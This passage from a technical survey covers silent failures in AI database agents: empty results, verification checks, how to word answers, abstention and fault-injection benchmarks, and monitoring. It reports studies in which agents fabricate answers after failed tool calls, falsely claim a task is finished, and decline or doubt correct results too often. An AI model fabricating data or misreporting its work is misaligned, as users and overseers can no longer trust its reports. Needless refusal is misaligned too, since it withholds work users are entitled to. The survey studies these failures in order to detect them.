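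One experiment tested three ways of prompting Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 BIRD questions. The model answered only 20 to 24 correctly, and between 46% and 59% of those correct answers had a trace that failed the checks. The confidence intervals are very wide (26% to 67% for the version with contracts), so the test doesn't show that contracts help. The automatic checker also failed some queries only because they were written differently from the reference. The experiment shows that the problem exists but doesn't establish how common it is.

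The checker used the reference query to determine which filters and joins were necessary. A deployed agent has no reference query, so it can check its SQL only against its own contract. If the contract leaves out the region, the SQL and the answer can both match it and still be wrong.

*VET* makes more of the trace checkable as the model writes it, by having the model reason in small steps of Python code and running each step on the real database. The zero for `region = 'SW'` could then show up as an intermediate result, before a later step hides it in a total.

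### Shared misreadings, cost and false alarms

A model that misreads a question may misread it again when it checks the answer. Self-review performed poorly in two tests. In Richardson's, one round raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet the model gave 99% of its revised queries a confidence of at least 0.9. *SQLens* reports that self-review with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 22 queries and broke 21.

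A different model helps. Richardson measured each check by how often it scores a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Check on GPT-4o-mini's queries | Score |
|---|---|
| How often repeated attempts gave the same SQL | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.724 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.770 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude together | 0.822 |

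The two strong judges were about equally good but made different mistakes, so using them together worked better than using either alone. A judge weaker than the model it checks is less useful. GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.677 when judging queries written by the stronger GPT-4.1-mini.

Different methods can also make different mistakes when the same model runs both. If Google's two methods missed errors independently, 39% of wrong queries would get past both, and the measured figure was 40%. Checks that only query the database avoid repeating the model's mistakes in another way, since a count for "SW" is 0 regardless of the model's assumptions. But the model still chooses what to count, so if it takes "sales" to mean the amount after refunds when the user meant before, every count and reconciliation can find no error.

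Checking a result can take almost no time or longer than the query itself. Zhou and Lin's software took about three millionths of a second to count repeated rows in a result already fetched. Google's two methods together need four model calls and over 90 seconds, which is too long for someone waiting in a chat but acceptable for a figure in a quarterly report. Counts can also cost money, since some cloud databases charge by the amount of data read. It seems sensible to run the counts on every empty or NULL result and on every join, and to save the model-based checks for answers where a mistake would have serious consequences.

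False alarms are the most serious cost when a check can block an answer. Google's generator was right on 73% of questions by the benchmarks' labels. With all three checks in place, it answered only 59% of them, and 83% of those answers were right. For every 1,000 questions, this works out as follows:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without checks | 730 | 270 | 0 |
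| All three checks must accept | 492 | 100 | 408 |

The checks stop 170 wrong answers but also hold back 238 right ones. On these numbers, blocking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong figure in a regulatory filing easily meets that threshold, but a wrong answer to a quick question that the user will check anyway probably doesn't. Flaws in the labels make this tradeoff look somewhat worse than it is.

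A warning can prompt a closer look at one part of the query instead of blocking the answer, and this works better when the warning is more specific. *SQLens* measured how often different warnings correctly identified a wrong query, for three systems that write SQL. The query was wrong in 76% to 96% of cases where a filter matched no rows, and in 50% to 87% of cases where the model itself suspected an error. When *SQLens* passed such warnings to the model one at a time and named the suspect part of the query, the model fixed 66 of the queries from the self-review test and broke 16.

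## What to tell the user when the data is missing or doubtful

Users usually don't see the queries behind an answer, so the agent has to tell them the results of its checks. "No data found" is too vague because it could mean that no matching data exists, that the query missed it, or that the query never finished.

### Four cases and how to word them

| Case | Question | Model answer |
|---|---|---|
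| Absence confirmed | Did the Southwest have any orders above 250? | "No. The Southwest has three orders, and the largest is for 200." |
| Nothing found, absence unconfirmed | What were completed sales in the Northwest? | "I found no orders under Northwest. The table lists only NORTHEAST and SOUTHWEST, so Northwest sales may be under another name or in another table." |
| Query failed | What were completed sales in the Southwest? | "I don't have a figure for the Southwest, because the database timed out twice. You could ask again in a few minutes." |
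| Answer found under a changed condition | What were completed sales in the Southwest in November? | "Completed sales in the Southwest were 200 across all recorded orders. The table has no order dates, so I couldn't limit the figure to November." |

The first answer needs the most evidence. The agent should give it only after confirming that the region is spelled correctly, every order has a region and an amount, and its account can see all the rows. If it hasn't confirmed all of this, it should use the second wording. The first answer also mentions the three orders and the largest amount, so a reader who knows the business can notice if the query used the wrong data.

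In the last answer, "across all recorded orders" is next to the number because people copy figures into reports without the sentence that follows, and a restriction placed there can easily get lost.

Some answers need to report both an empty result and a missing value. If a user asks about cancelled orders in the Northeast, the agent could answer, "No Northeast order has the status CANCELLED, but one order there, for 90, has no status." Without the second half, the user would conclude that no Northeast order was cancelled, when the one without a status might have been.

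### Correcting the question instead of answering "none"

Kaplan's 1978 paper *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* addressed this problem and described CO-OP, a program that answered English questions about a database. A journal article on CO-OP, *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System*, followed in 1982.

Kaplan illustrates the problem with an invented exchange. A user asks a typical system which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system returns an empty set. The user asks whether anyone failed the course, and the system answers no. The user asks how many people passed, and the system answers zero. The user finally asks whether the course was given at all, and the system answers that it wasn't. Every answer was correct, but the first three left the user believing that the course had taken place. Kaplan calls this "stonewalling".

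The user had falsely presumed that CIS500 had run. Kaplan defines a presumption as a statement that follows from every possible direct answer to a question except at most one. If any student got an F in CIS500, the course must have run. If it hadn't run, the only possible answer was "none", and someone who knew that would have no reason to ask. Answering only "none" therefore reinforces the mistake, which a cooperative speaker would correct.

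CO-OP found such mistakes without special knowledge of the subject. It turned each question into a graph of sets and the relations between them. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" gives four sets: students, Fs, courses and Linguistics. The user presumes that every connected part of this graph has something in it. CO-OP ran the connected parts as separate queries only when the whole query returned nothing. It then reported the smallest empty part, for example "I don't know of any linguistics courses."

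The same method works when a user asks about completed sales in the Northwest. The `orders` table has six orders, four of them completed, but none in the Northwest. The agent would reply "I don't know of any orders in the Northwest", which is more informative than "none" and doesn't claim that the company sold nothing there. The agent already has these counts if it has tested each filter separately.

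If a query with the faulty filter `region = 'SW'` returns nothing, the agent's reply should include the literal value: "I found no orders with the region code SW." A user who knows the company's codes will see the mistake at once, but won't be able to if the agent translates the code back into "the Southwest".

A query can return nothing even when the user's assumptions are all true. In a sample session on a live database of research projects, the user asked what NASA Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods. CO-OP replied that it had found nothing, then offered a list of everything the agency's headquarters sponsored. An agent could likewise add to its answer about the Northeast that the table's only cancelled order, for 200, is in the Southwest. This differs from silently dropping the region because the user gets the answer to the original question first and can see that the rest is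 extra.

### What later work added

*An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) surveys the research that followed. Much of it started from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that a speaker in a cooperative conversation should be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as necessary. Aravind Joshi extended the maxim of truthfulness, adding that a speaker should also avoid true statements that may lead the listener to a false conclusion.

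Julia Hirschberg's work shows how easily an answer can imply more than it states. "No employees own red cars" suggests that some employees own cars of other colours, since otherwise the speaker would have said that no employee owns a car. Similarly, "There were no completed sales in the Northwest" suggests that the company has a Northwest region, perhaps with some cancelled orders.

Janas, like Kaplan, proposed reporting the smallest failing part of a query. A query with *n* conditions has 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 2 smaller parts, so four conditions give 14 parts to test. Skipping the unconnected parts usually saves a lot of work, but in the worst case the number to test grows exponentially. This growth hardly matters for a query with two or three filters.

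Other researchers distinguished what a database doesn't currently contain from what it can't contain. When a user asked which professors take a certain course, a system by Mays could explain that professors teach courses and students take them. Gal and Minker used a database's integrity constraints, the rules its data must obey, to give similar explanations. If the `status` column allowed only COMPLETED and CANCELLED, the agent could tell a user who asked about returned orders that this table doesn't record returns. That is better than answering "no returned orders", which would encourage the user to ask again later.

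Other work looked for results that nearly match a request. Cuppens and Demolombe give the example of a user who asks for a flight from Paris to Washington between 17:00 and 21:00, and a system that might offer one at 21:05. Motro proposed letting users choose which conditions to loosen. An agent that can't find an exact match could also offer a close one, as long as it clearly states how the result differs from the request.

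These systems mostly wrote their replies by fixed rules, so a programmer decided how they would respond to an empty result. A language model writes its own reply and may ignore the evidence, so developers need a way to make it commit to one case before it answers.

### A status line before the answer

Sethi and colleagues tested how models respond to unusable tool results. They added an instruction at the end of the prompt that required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering. The model had to choose FAILED whenever the tool hadn't returned a usable value, which included errors, empty results, nulls, redacted values, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape.

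This prompt cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%, compared with 4.51% and 6.54% for two prompts that only asked the model to verify the result. Of the 688 main items, 92 improved and one got worse. The researchers attribute the drop to the prompt naming an alternative to answering, although the list of failures may also have helped.

The line helped less when the researchers added it to the prompts of three agent frameworks:

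| Framework | Dishonest answers without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (half of the domains) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

Software can also act on the line. Between 99.69% and 99.89% of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports. When the model left out the line, 45.8% to 49.1% of the answers were fabrications, so an application should treat a missing line as a warning and hold the answer back.

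A correct FAILED status can still come with a false explanation from the model, such as a privacy rule that doesn't exist. An application can keep false explanations from reaching the user by replacing the model's explanation with a fixed sentence whenever the status is FAILED, but the user then loses any useful detail.

The researchers tested the status line only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every simulated tool result was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would have looked excellent, and the test can't show how often the line makes a model reject a good result.

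The two labels are also too few for a database agent. The instruction counts every empty result as a failure, so the agent would report a confirmed absence as `FAILED`. An untested extension for SQL could offer five labels: `FOUND`, `FOUND_CHANGED`, `NONE_CONFIRMED`, `NONE_UNCONFIRMED` and `FAILED`. The software could reject `NONE_CONFIRMED` unless the agent had run the checks.

### Permission to decline works only with evidence

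The tool results in that benchmark were obviously useless. A query can also return a wrong number that looks normal, and then nothing in the result shows that the model should write FAILED.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on counting the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. The catalogue service silently mishandled some of the conditions and returned a plausible count. In some versions of the test, the software around the model compared related counts and warned the model if they were inconsistent.

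| What the researchers added | Wrong answers when the service was faulty | Right answers when it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 73.3% | 86.1% |
| A warning that the result had failed a check | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Both the warning and the permission | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Software that withheld any count that failed the check | 1.7% | 84.9% |

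Permission alone had almost no effect, since nothing prompted the models to use it. The warning alone had little more effect. Combining the two worked, which supports the idea that models need a named alternative, but the error rate ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model.

Results varied among newer models too. With both the warning and the permission, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 2.3% of faulty runs, compared with 35.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 45.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The three also became too cautious. When the service worked, their average share of right answers fell from 92.1% to 78.7%. When the software withheld the bad counts instead, they gave wrong answers in at most 1.4% of faulty runs and right answers in 98.1% of runs where the service worked.

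So a developer who has a reliable check should let the software enforce it. But withholding a count doesn't recover the right one, and with a faulty service, the open models answered "cannot be determined" in 95.8% of runs. The check also suited the faults in this test well. On six kinds of fault that the researchers wrote later, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

Missing values can also cause false alarms. The check assumes that the rows meeting a condition and the rows failing it add up to the whole table, which isn't true of `status` because order 6 has a NULL there. An agent with this check would withhold a correct count of completed orders unless it counted NULLs separately.

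### Hedging

A model that doubts its result can also give the figure with a warning. This avoids presenting a false figure as fact, but Li and colleagues object that it leaves the user, who knows less than the agent, to resolve the doubt. A manager who reads "Southwest sales were 0, but the data may be incomplete" can do little except ignore the warning or ask an analyst.

Dip and colleagues found that models often hedge in this way. After a warning about a result, the models' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning but still gave the wrong count.

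The objection applies mainly to doubts that the agent could have resolved. If it suspects that "SW" is the wrong code, it should list the regions instead of mentioning the suspicion. Some doubts remain after every available check, and then a caveat is simply part of an accurate answer. It should name the specific gap and, if possible, what would close it:

| Vague | Specific |
|---|---|
| "Completed sales in the Northeast were about 200, but this may not be accurate." | "Completed sales in the Northeast were 200, or 290 if order 6, which has no status, went through." |
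| "There may be no Northwest sales." | "I found no region called Northwest. Does the company use another name for it?" |

The specific versions give the user a question that a colleague could answer. An agent should also leave out caveats it has no particular reason for. If every answer ends with a reminder that data can be incomplete, the reader can't tell which answers need checking.

### The cost of declining too often

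If a test counts only false figures, an agent that never gives a figure gets a perfect score. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks. In one task, the agent should do what the user asks. In the other, the researchers changed a single detail so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification, for example by making a tool fail or two records disagree. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

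On 263 pairs, the best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. On average, models handled 80.6% of the first kind of task correctly and 59.1% of the second, so they acted when they shouldn't more often than they held back when they should have acted. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only exception, with 76.5% and 79.0%. Gemini 3 Flash was at the other extreme, with 91.7% and 43.6%. (Some failures on the first kind of task may reflect a lack of skill and not excessive caution.)

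Pairs with conflicting evidence were the hardest, with an average pass rate of 28%, compared with 67% when the agent lacked a necessary tool. Data agents face this kind of conflict when two totals don't agree. When the problem appeared only during the work, 74% of failures came after the model had seen it in a tool result.

In 17.8% of the runs where an agent should have declined, it took no harmful action but also didn't say it was declining. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the user gets no signal to act on. The tests cover many kinds of office task, and only about half of the pairs asked for information rather than a change to stored data, so the percentages won't carry over directly to SQL agents.

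For SQL, the Google study of query checks shows the price of caution more directly. Alrashed and colleagues score a system by giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for a wrong answer. The last column below applies the same formula to their figures:

| Checks before answering | Questions answered | Right, of those answered | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 2 | Score, penalty 10 |
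|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.0% | 0.46 | 0.19 | −2.0 |
| Direct critique only | 89.5% | 76.4% | 0.47 | 0.26 | −1.4 |
| All three must accept | 59.2% | 83.1% | 0.39 | 0.29 | −0.5 |

Declining a few of the most doubtful questions scored slightly better than answering everything, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was no larger than the reward for a right one. Once the penalty is about five times the reward, even the strictest setting scores below zero, and the agent would do better to leave every question to a person. The true threshold is probably higher because the benchmarks' labels are flawed.

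Checks based on a model's own doubts can lead it to decline questions it would have answered correctly. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested methods in which a model questions itself before answering general questions. With one of these methods, the model declined 12.3% of the questions, but it had got only 31.3% of those wrong with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

The scoring formula gives every declined answer zero points, but "I found no region called Northwest" is more useful to a user than silence. Alrashed and colleagues argue that when a question is ambiguous, a system should ask what the user meant or answer every plausible reading, and should decline only when the data is missing. If it isn't clear whether "sales" includes refunded money, the agent can answer, "Completed sales in the Southwest were 200 before refunds and 180 after."

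## Testing an agent for silent failures

Developers can instruct an agent to check empty results, but only a test shows whether it does. The usual score for agents that write SQL is execution accuracy, the share of test questions on which the agent's query returns the same result as a reference query. An agent can score well on this measure and still fail silently.

### What execution accuracy misses

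Execution accuracy doesn't measure what the agent tells the user. If the query correctly returns 200 for the Southwest but the agent tells the user 250, the agent still passes. If the query wrongly returns nothing, the agent fails whether it says that it found no data or that there were no sales.

Empty results can also let a wrong query pass a test. Suppose a test question asks for cancelled orders in the Northeast, and the reference query correctly returns no rows. A query with the invented code `region = 'NE'` also returns no rows, so it counts as a match. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025) describes this flaw, and *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) adds that it is worst on test databases with little data, where many wrong queries return nothing.

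A test that compares an agent's results with a reference query's can also mark a correct answer wrong. The Microsoft team that tested Databricks' Genie asked for the percentage of returns with a warranty claim, and the reference query returned 53.30. The team's own agent returned the same percentage and the two counts used to calculate it. The comparison initially marked this answer wrong because the columns differed, although a careful agent should show those counts.

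*ESQ-Bench* (2026) adds a measure called semantic recall, the share of the reference query's rows that the agent's query also returns. If a user asks for every order except cancelled ones, and one of the five matching orders has a null status, the filter `status <> 'CANCELLED'` misses that order. The query scores 0.8, where execution accuracy would give 0. But a query that omits the filter scores 1 despite returning cancelled orders too. The formula also divides by zero when the right answer is empty, so those cases need a separate score.

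### Errors in the reference answers

A test can mark a correct agent wrong if the reference query is flawed. Alrashed and colleagues found that flawed reference queries accounted for over two-thirds of the apparent failures of Google's query generator on the Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA benchmarks. The generator had matched the reference queries on 73% of questions. If its own queries were correct wherever the reference was flawed, its real accuracy was above 90%, ignoring queries that matched only by luck.

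*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes another audit. An AI agent ran test queries and drafted a report on each question, and SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 52.8% of the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, and in 62.8% of the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that have public reference queries. One of the Spider reference queries should find the weather near a point in the Persian Gulf, but it swaps longitude and latitude and searches in Ukraine.

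Other estimates for BIRD are lower. *NL2SQL-BUGs* reports 6.9%, and a team at Arcwise found 32.3% in an earlier audit of Mini-Dev. Jin and colleagues also count ambiguous questions and mistaken hints as errors, which probably explains part of the difference.

The errors affect which agent looks best. Jin and colleagues corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 agents on it. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and some agents moved nine places. With 100 questions, each score is uncertain by 8 to 10 percentage points either way, so another sample might produce a different order. Still, a public leaderboard is a weak basis for choosing an agent. A few dozen questions about the company's own data are more useful, provided two people have checked every answer.

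### Matched pairs

A test for false absence has to include cases where "none" is correct, or an agent could pass by doubting every empty result. One way to do this is to ask the same question of two versions of a database, one sound and one faulty. The obvious query returns the same result from both, but that result is correct only for the sound one.

| Cause | Question | Sound version | Faulty version | Both return |
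|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored spelling | Which Northeast orders were cancelled? | Order 6 is COMPLETED | Order 6 is CANCELED, with one L | no rows |
| NULL in a `NOT IN` list | Which orders have no recorded payment? | Every order has a payment | Orders 1, 3 and 6 have none | no rows |
| Hidden rows | Which Northeast orders were cancelled? | Order 6 is COMPLETED | Order 6 is CANCELLED, but a policy hides it | no rows |
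| Silent drop | What were completed sales in the Southwest? | Order 3 is COMPLETED | Order 3 is CANCELLED, but the tool ignores the status filter | 400 |
| Row limit | Which orders are in the table? | Only orders 1 to 4 exist | Six orders exist, but the tool returns four | four orders |

In the second pair, both versions of `payments` also contain a payment without an order number.

The first pair is a harder test than it looks because order 3 still has the status CANCELLED. Each filter therefore matches some rows by itself, and the counts are identical to those for a true absence. An agent can find the second spelling only by listing the stored statuses. The test would be easier if the status were misspelled on every cancelled order, because the status filter would then match no rows by itself.

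A real test needs thousands of rows, because with only six orders, an agent could read them all and avoid most of the traps. The test should also use the same query tool and the same kind of account as the live agent. As in AgentAbstain, the agent should pass a pair only if it handles both versions correctly.

An overall pass rate won't tell the developer what to fix, so it helps to keep five scores:

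| Score | What to count | In which runs |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent finds the fault or tells the user that the result is doubtful | Faulty version |
| Recovery | The final answer is correct | Faulty version, if the agent can reach the right answer |
| False absence | The agent tells the user that nothing exists | Faulty version, where records exist |
| Fabrication | The agent states a value that no tool output supports | Both versions |
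| Needless doubt | The agent withholds or questions a correct result | Sound version |

The agent can't recover in the hidden-rows pair. Its best answer is that it found nothing and may not be able to see every order. Some agents will avoid a trap, for example by listing the statuses before they filter. The developer should count these runs separately, since they are the best outcome but don't show how the agent reacts to a misleading result.

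An agent's needless doubt can inflate its detection score. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and injected a single fault into most runs. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

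Detection doesn't guarantee recovery. Kraishan's agents recovered in 55.6% of the runs where they noticed the problem and 55.7% of those where they didn't. Among runs with the same kind of fault, they recovered modestly more often when they noticed it, partly because of differences between the models.

Because the tester knows the right answer to each question, code can check most figures. The wording of the agent's answer is harder to score. Kraishan asked a model to sort the agent's reactions into three categories, but its labels agreed poorly with a human's. Asking only whether the agent had treated the result as a problem raised agreement to 85.9%. Soni combined fixed rules with two model judges and took a majority vote. Whatever the method, someone should label a sample by hand without seeing the automatic labels.

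### How many runs are enough

Models can answer the same question differently each time, so one clean run is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a rate of 5% and 60 runs, this chance is 4.6%. A tester who sees 60 clean runs can therefore rule out failure rates of 5% or more with 95% confidence, but not much lower rates. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three.

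| Independent runs without a failure | The true failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only runs on the faulty versions count towards a limit on false absence, because the agent can't make that mistake on the sound versions.

Repeating one question 60 times doesn't give 60 independent runs. Suppose an agent always fails on one in ten types of question and never on the others. A test of six randomly chosen types, with ten runs of each, would miss the problem 53% of the time, while a test of 60 randomly chosen types, with one run of each, would miss it only 0.2% of the time.

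Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test of 12 models, each run 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The best model, GPT-5.4, passed 65.36% of its runs. It passed all 20 runs on 128 tasks and none on 45, so its success depended heavily on the task. If every run had had the same independent 65.36% chance of passing, it would have passed all 20 runs on almost no task.

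Kraishan allowed for this dependence when calculating a 95% interval for the 58.8% detection rate. The interval is 45.7% to 71.2%, but treating the 374 runs as independent would have narrowed it to about 54% to 64%. With a fixed budget, adding questions is usually better than adding repeats, though a few repeats are still needed to find questions on which the agent fails only sometimes.

### Ways to inject a fault

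A developer can plant a misspelt status value in a test database. Faults in tools and outside services are harder to reproduce, and researchers have tested for them using simulated tools, altered responses and live systems.

Simulated tools return prepared responses, so every model gets the same fault. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 270 such tools and 400 tasks for *When Tools Fail*. Even when warned in the prompt that tools might fail, agents recovered from plausible but wrong responses 37 percentage points less often than from explicit errors.

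*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also used simulated tools, for jobs such as booking flights. Rewording the tasks and injecting faults together lowered the success rate from 96.9% to 84.0%. The benchmark lists empty responses as a fault, but Gupta did not inject them. An agent could do well on this test and still misread every empty result, so it helps to check which faults a benchmark actually injects.

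Other tests let the tool run and change its response before it reaches the agent. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite tool responses and user requests in existing benchmarks. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% across 24 models. They took the types of noise from real interaction logs, but tuned the rewriting to lower a strong reference agent's performance as much as possible while keeping each task solvable. The 20.8% is therefore a stress-test result, and the drop may be smaller in ordinary use. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes altering the responses of real operating-system calls, for example by cutting off a result without an error.

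Li and colleagues object to simulators that generate responses from a service's documentation. No documentation mentions that a service silently discards a parameter, so the simulator won't reproduce that failure, and the agent gets credit for robustness that nobody tested. They also point out that the noise types in *AgentNoiseBench* don't include silently discarded parameters.

The researchers instead tested live services, where the data can change between calls and the tester may not know the right answer. One vendor returned the same error code for too many requests as for a bad value, so the researchers had to repeat each rejected call to tell the two apart.

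The objection is weaker for SQL because a developer can run the real database software on invented data. NULLs, collations and row-level security then behave as they do in production. But if the developer replaces the query tool around the database with a simplified copy, the test will miss any filter that the real tool drops or any row limit that it applies without warning.

The agent also has to encounter the fault for the test to work. Two of Kraishan's four faults depended on the agent calling a particular tool, and they took effect in only 71% and 74% of runs. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching the fault to whichever of several equivalent tools the agent called first.

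### Monitoring a deployed agent

Once real users start asking questions, execution accuracy is no longer available, because nobody has written a reference query for each new question, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out. The developer has to work from logs. ClickHouse, a database company, records the questions, the SQL and the result sets of its internal data agent, which handles around 100 messages on a typical weekday. To trace a silent failure, a log should contain:

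- the user's question and the agent's final answer, word for word
- every query as the database ran it, with the account and the copy of the database
- the result, the number of rows matched and returned, and whether the tool cut any
- the time and the versions of the model, its instructions and the tool

Query results can contain private data, so the log needs the same access limits as the database. A simple program can flag likely false absences, such as an answer of "no" or zero that the agent gives after an empty result without running another query. Reviewers should also check a random sample of unflagged answers, because the program catches only the patterns it was written to find.

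Having another model read the transcripts to find silent failures can be unreliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, where an agent claims to have finished a task but the records show that it hasn't. False success made up 36% of the failures in the main data, a set of 9,876 customer-service runs. Five judge models tried to tell false successes from real ones. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and giving them the full task specification didn't help.

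The judges rated runs that ended with confident phrases like "successfully" as more likely to be complete, regardless of what had happened. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When each method could flag 10% of runs for review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%.

Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa. Advani recommends using such classifiers to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the records directly when mistakes would be serious.

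Judges may do better on database answers. Two judges together scored 0.82 in Richardson's test, where they compared a single query with a question. But a judge that reads only an empty result and the sentence "There were no sales" has no more information than the agent had, so it needs to query the database itself.

ThinkingBox, the Microsoft test system, checks the records directly. In one task, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent might reply that it has added the request but leave the booking's `special_requests` field empty. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the data, and a simulated user supplies details such as the booking number when asked. At the end, code compares the whole database with the expected final state. A judge model answers only a narrow question about the reply, such as whether it mentions that the room is subject to availability.

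The agent may call its tools in any order, since Microsoft found that prescribing the steps would fail valid solutions. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* says that ThinkingBox reports breakdowns of the test system separately, so they don't count against the agent. On average, in 77.5% of failed runs, the agent didn't recover after a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. One limitation is that the test databases are small. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), they have 72 to 231 rows each, so finding a record is much easier than in a company's real system.

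*Agent-Diff* (2026) takes a similar approach and scores agents on how the data changed during a run. An agent that only answers questions should leave the data unchanged, so this check can confirm that it did but can't show whether its answer was right. Kraishan likewise found that runs with a silently corrupted value reached the expected final state about as often as fault-free runs, because the value affected what the agent reported but often not what it did. A read-only agent's answers need to be compared with answers from an independent source. For example, its developer could ask it every morning for a few figures that the finance team has already confirmed, including one that is truly zero.
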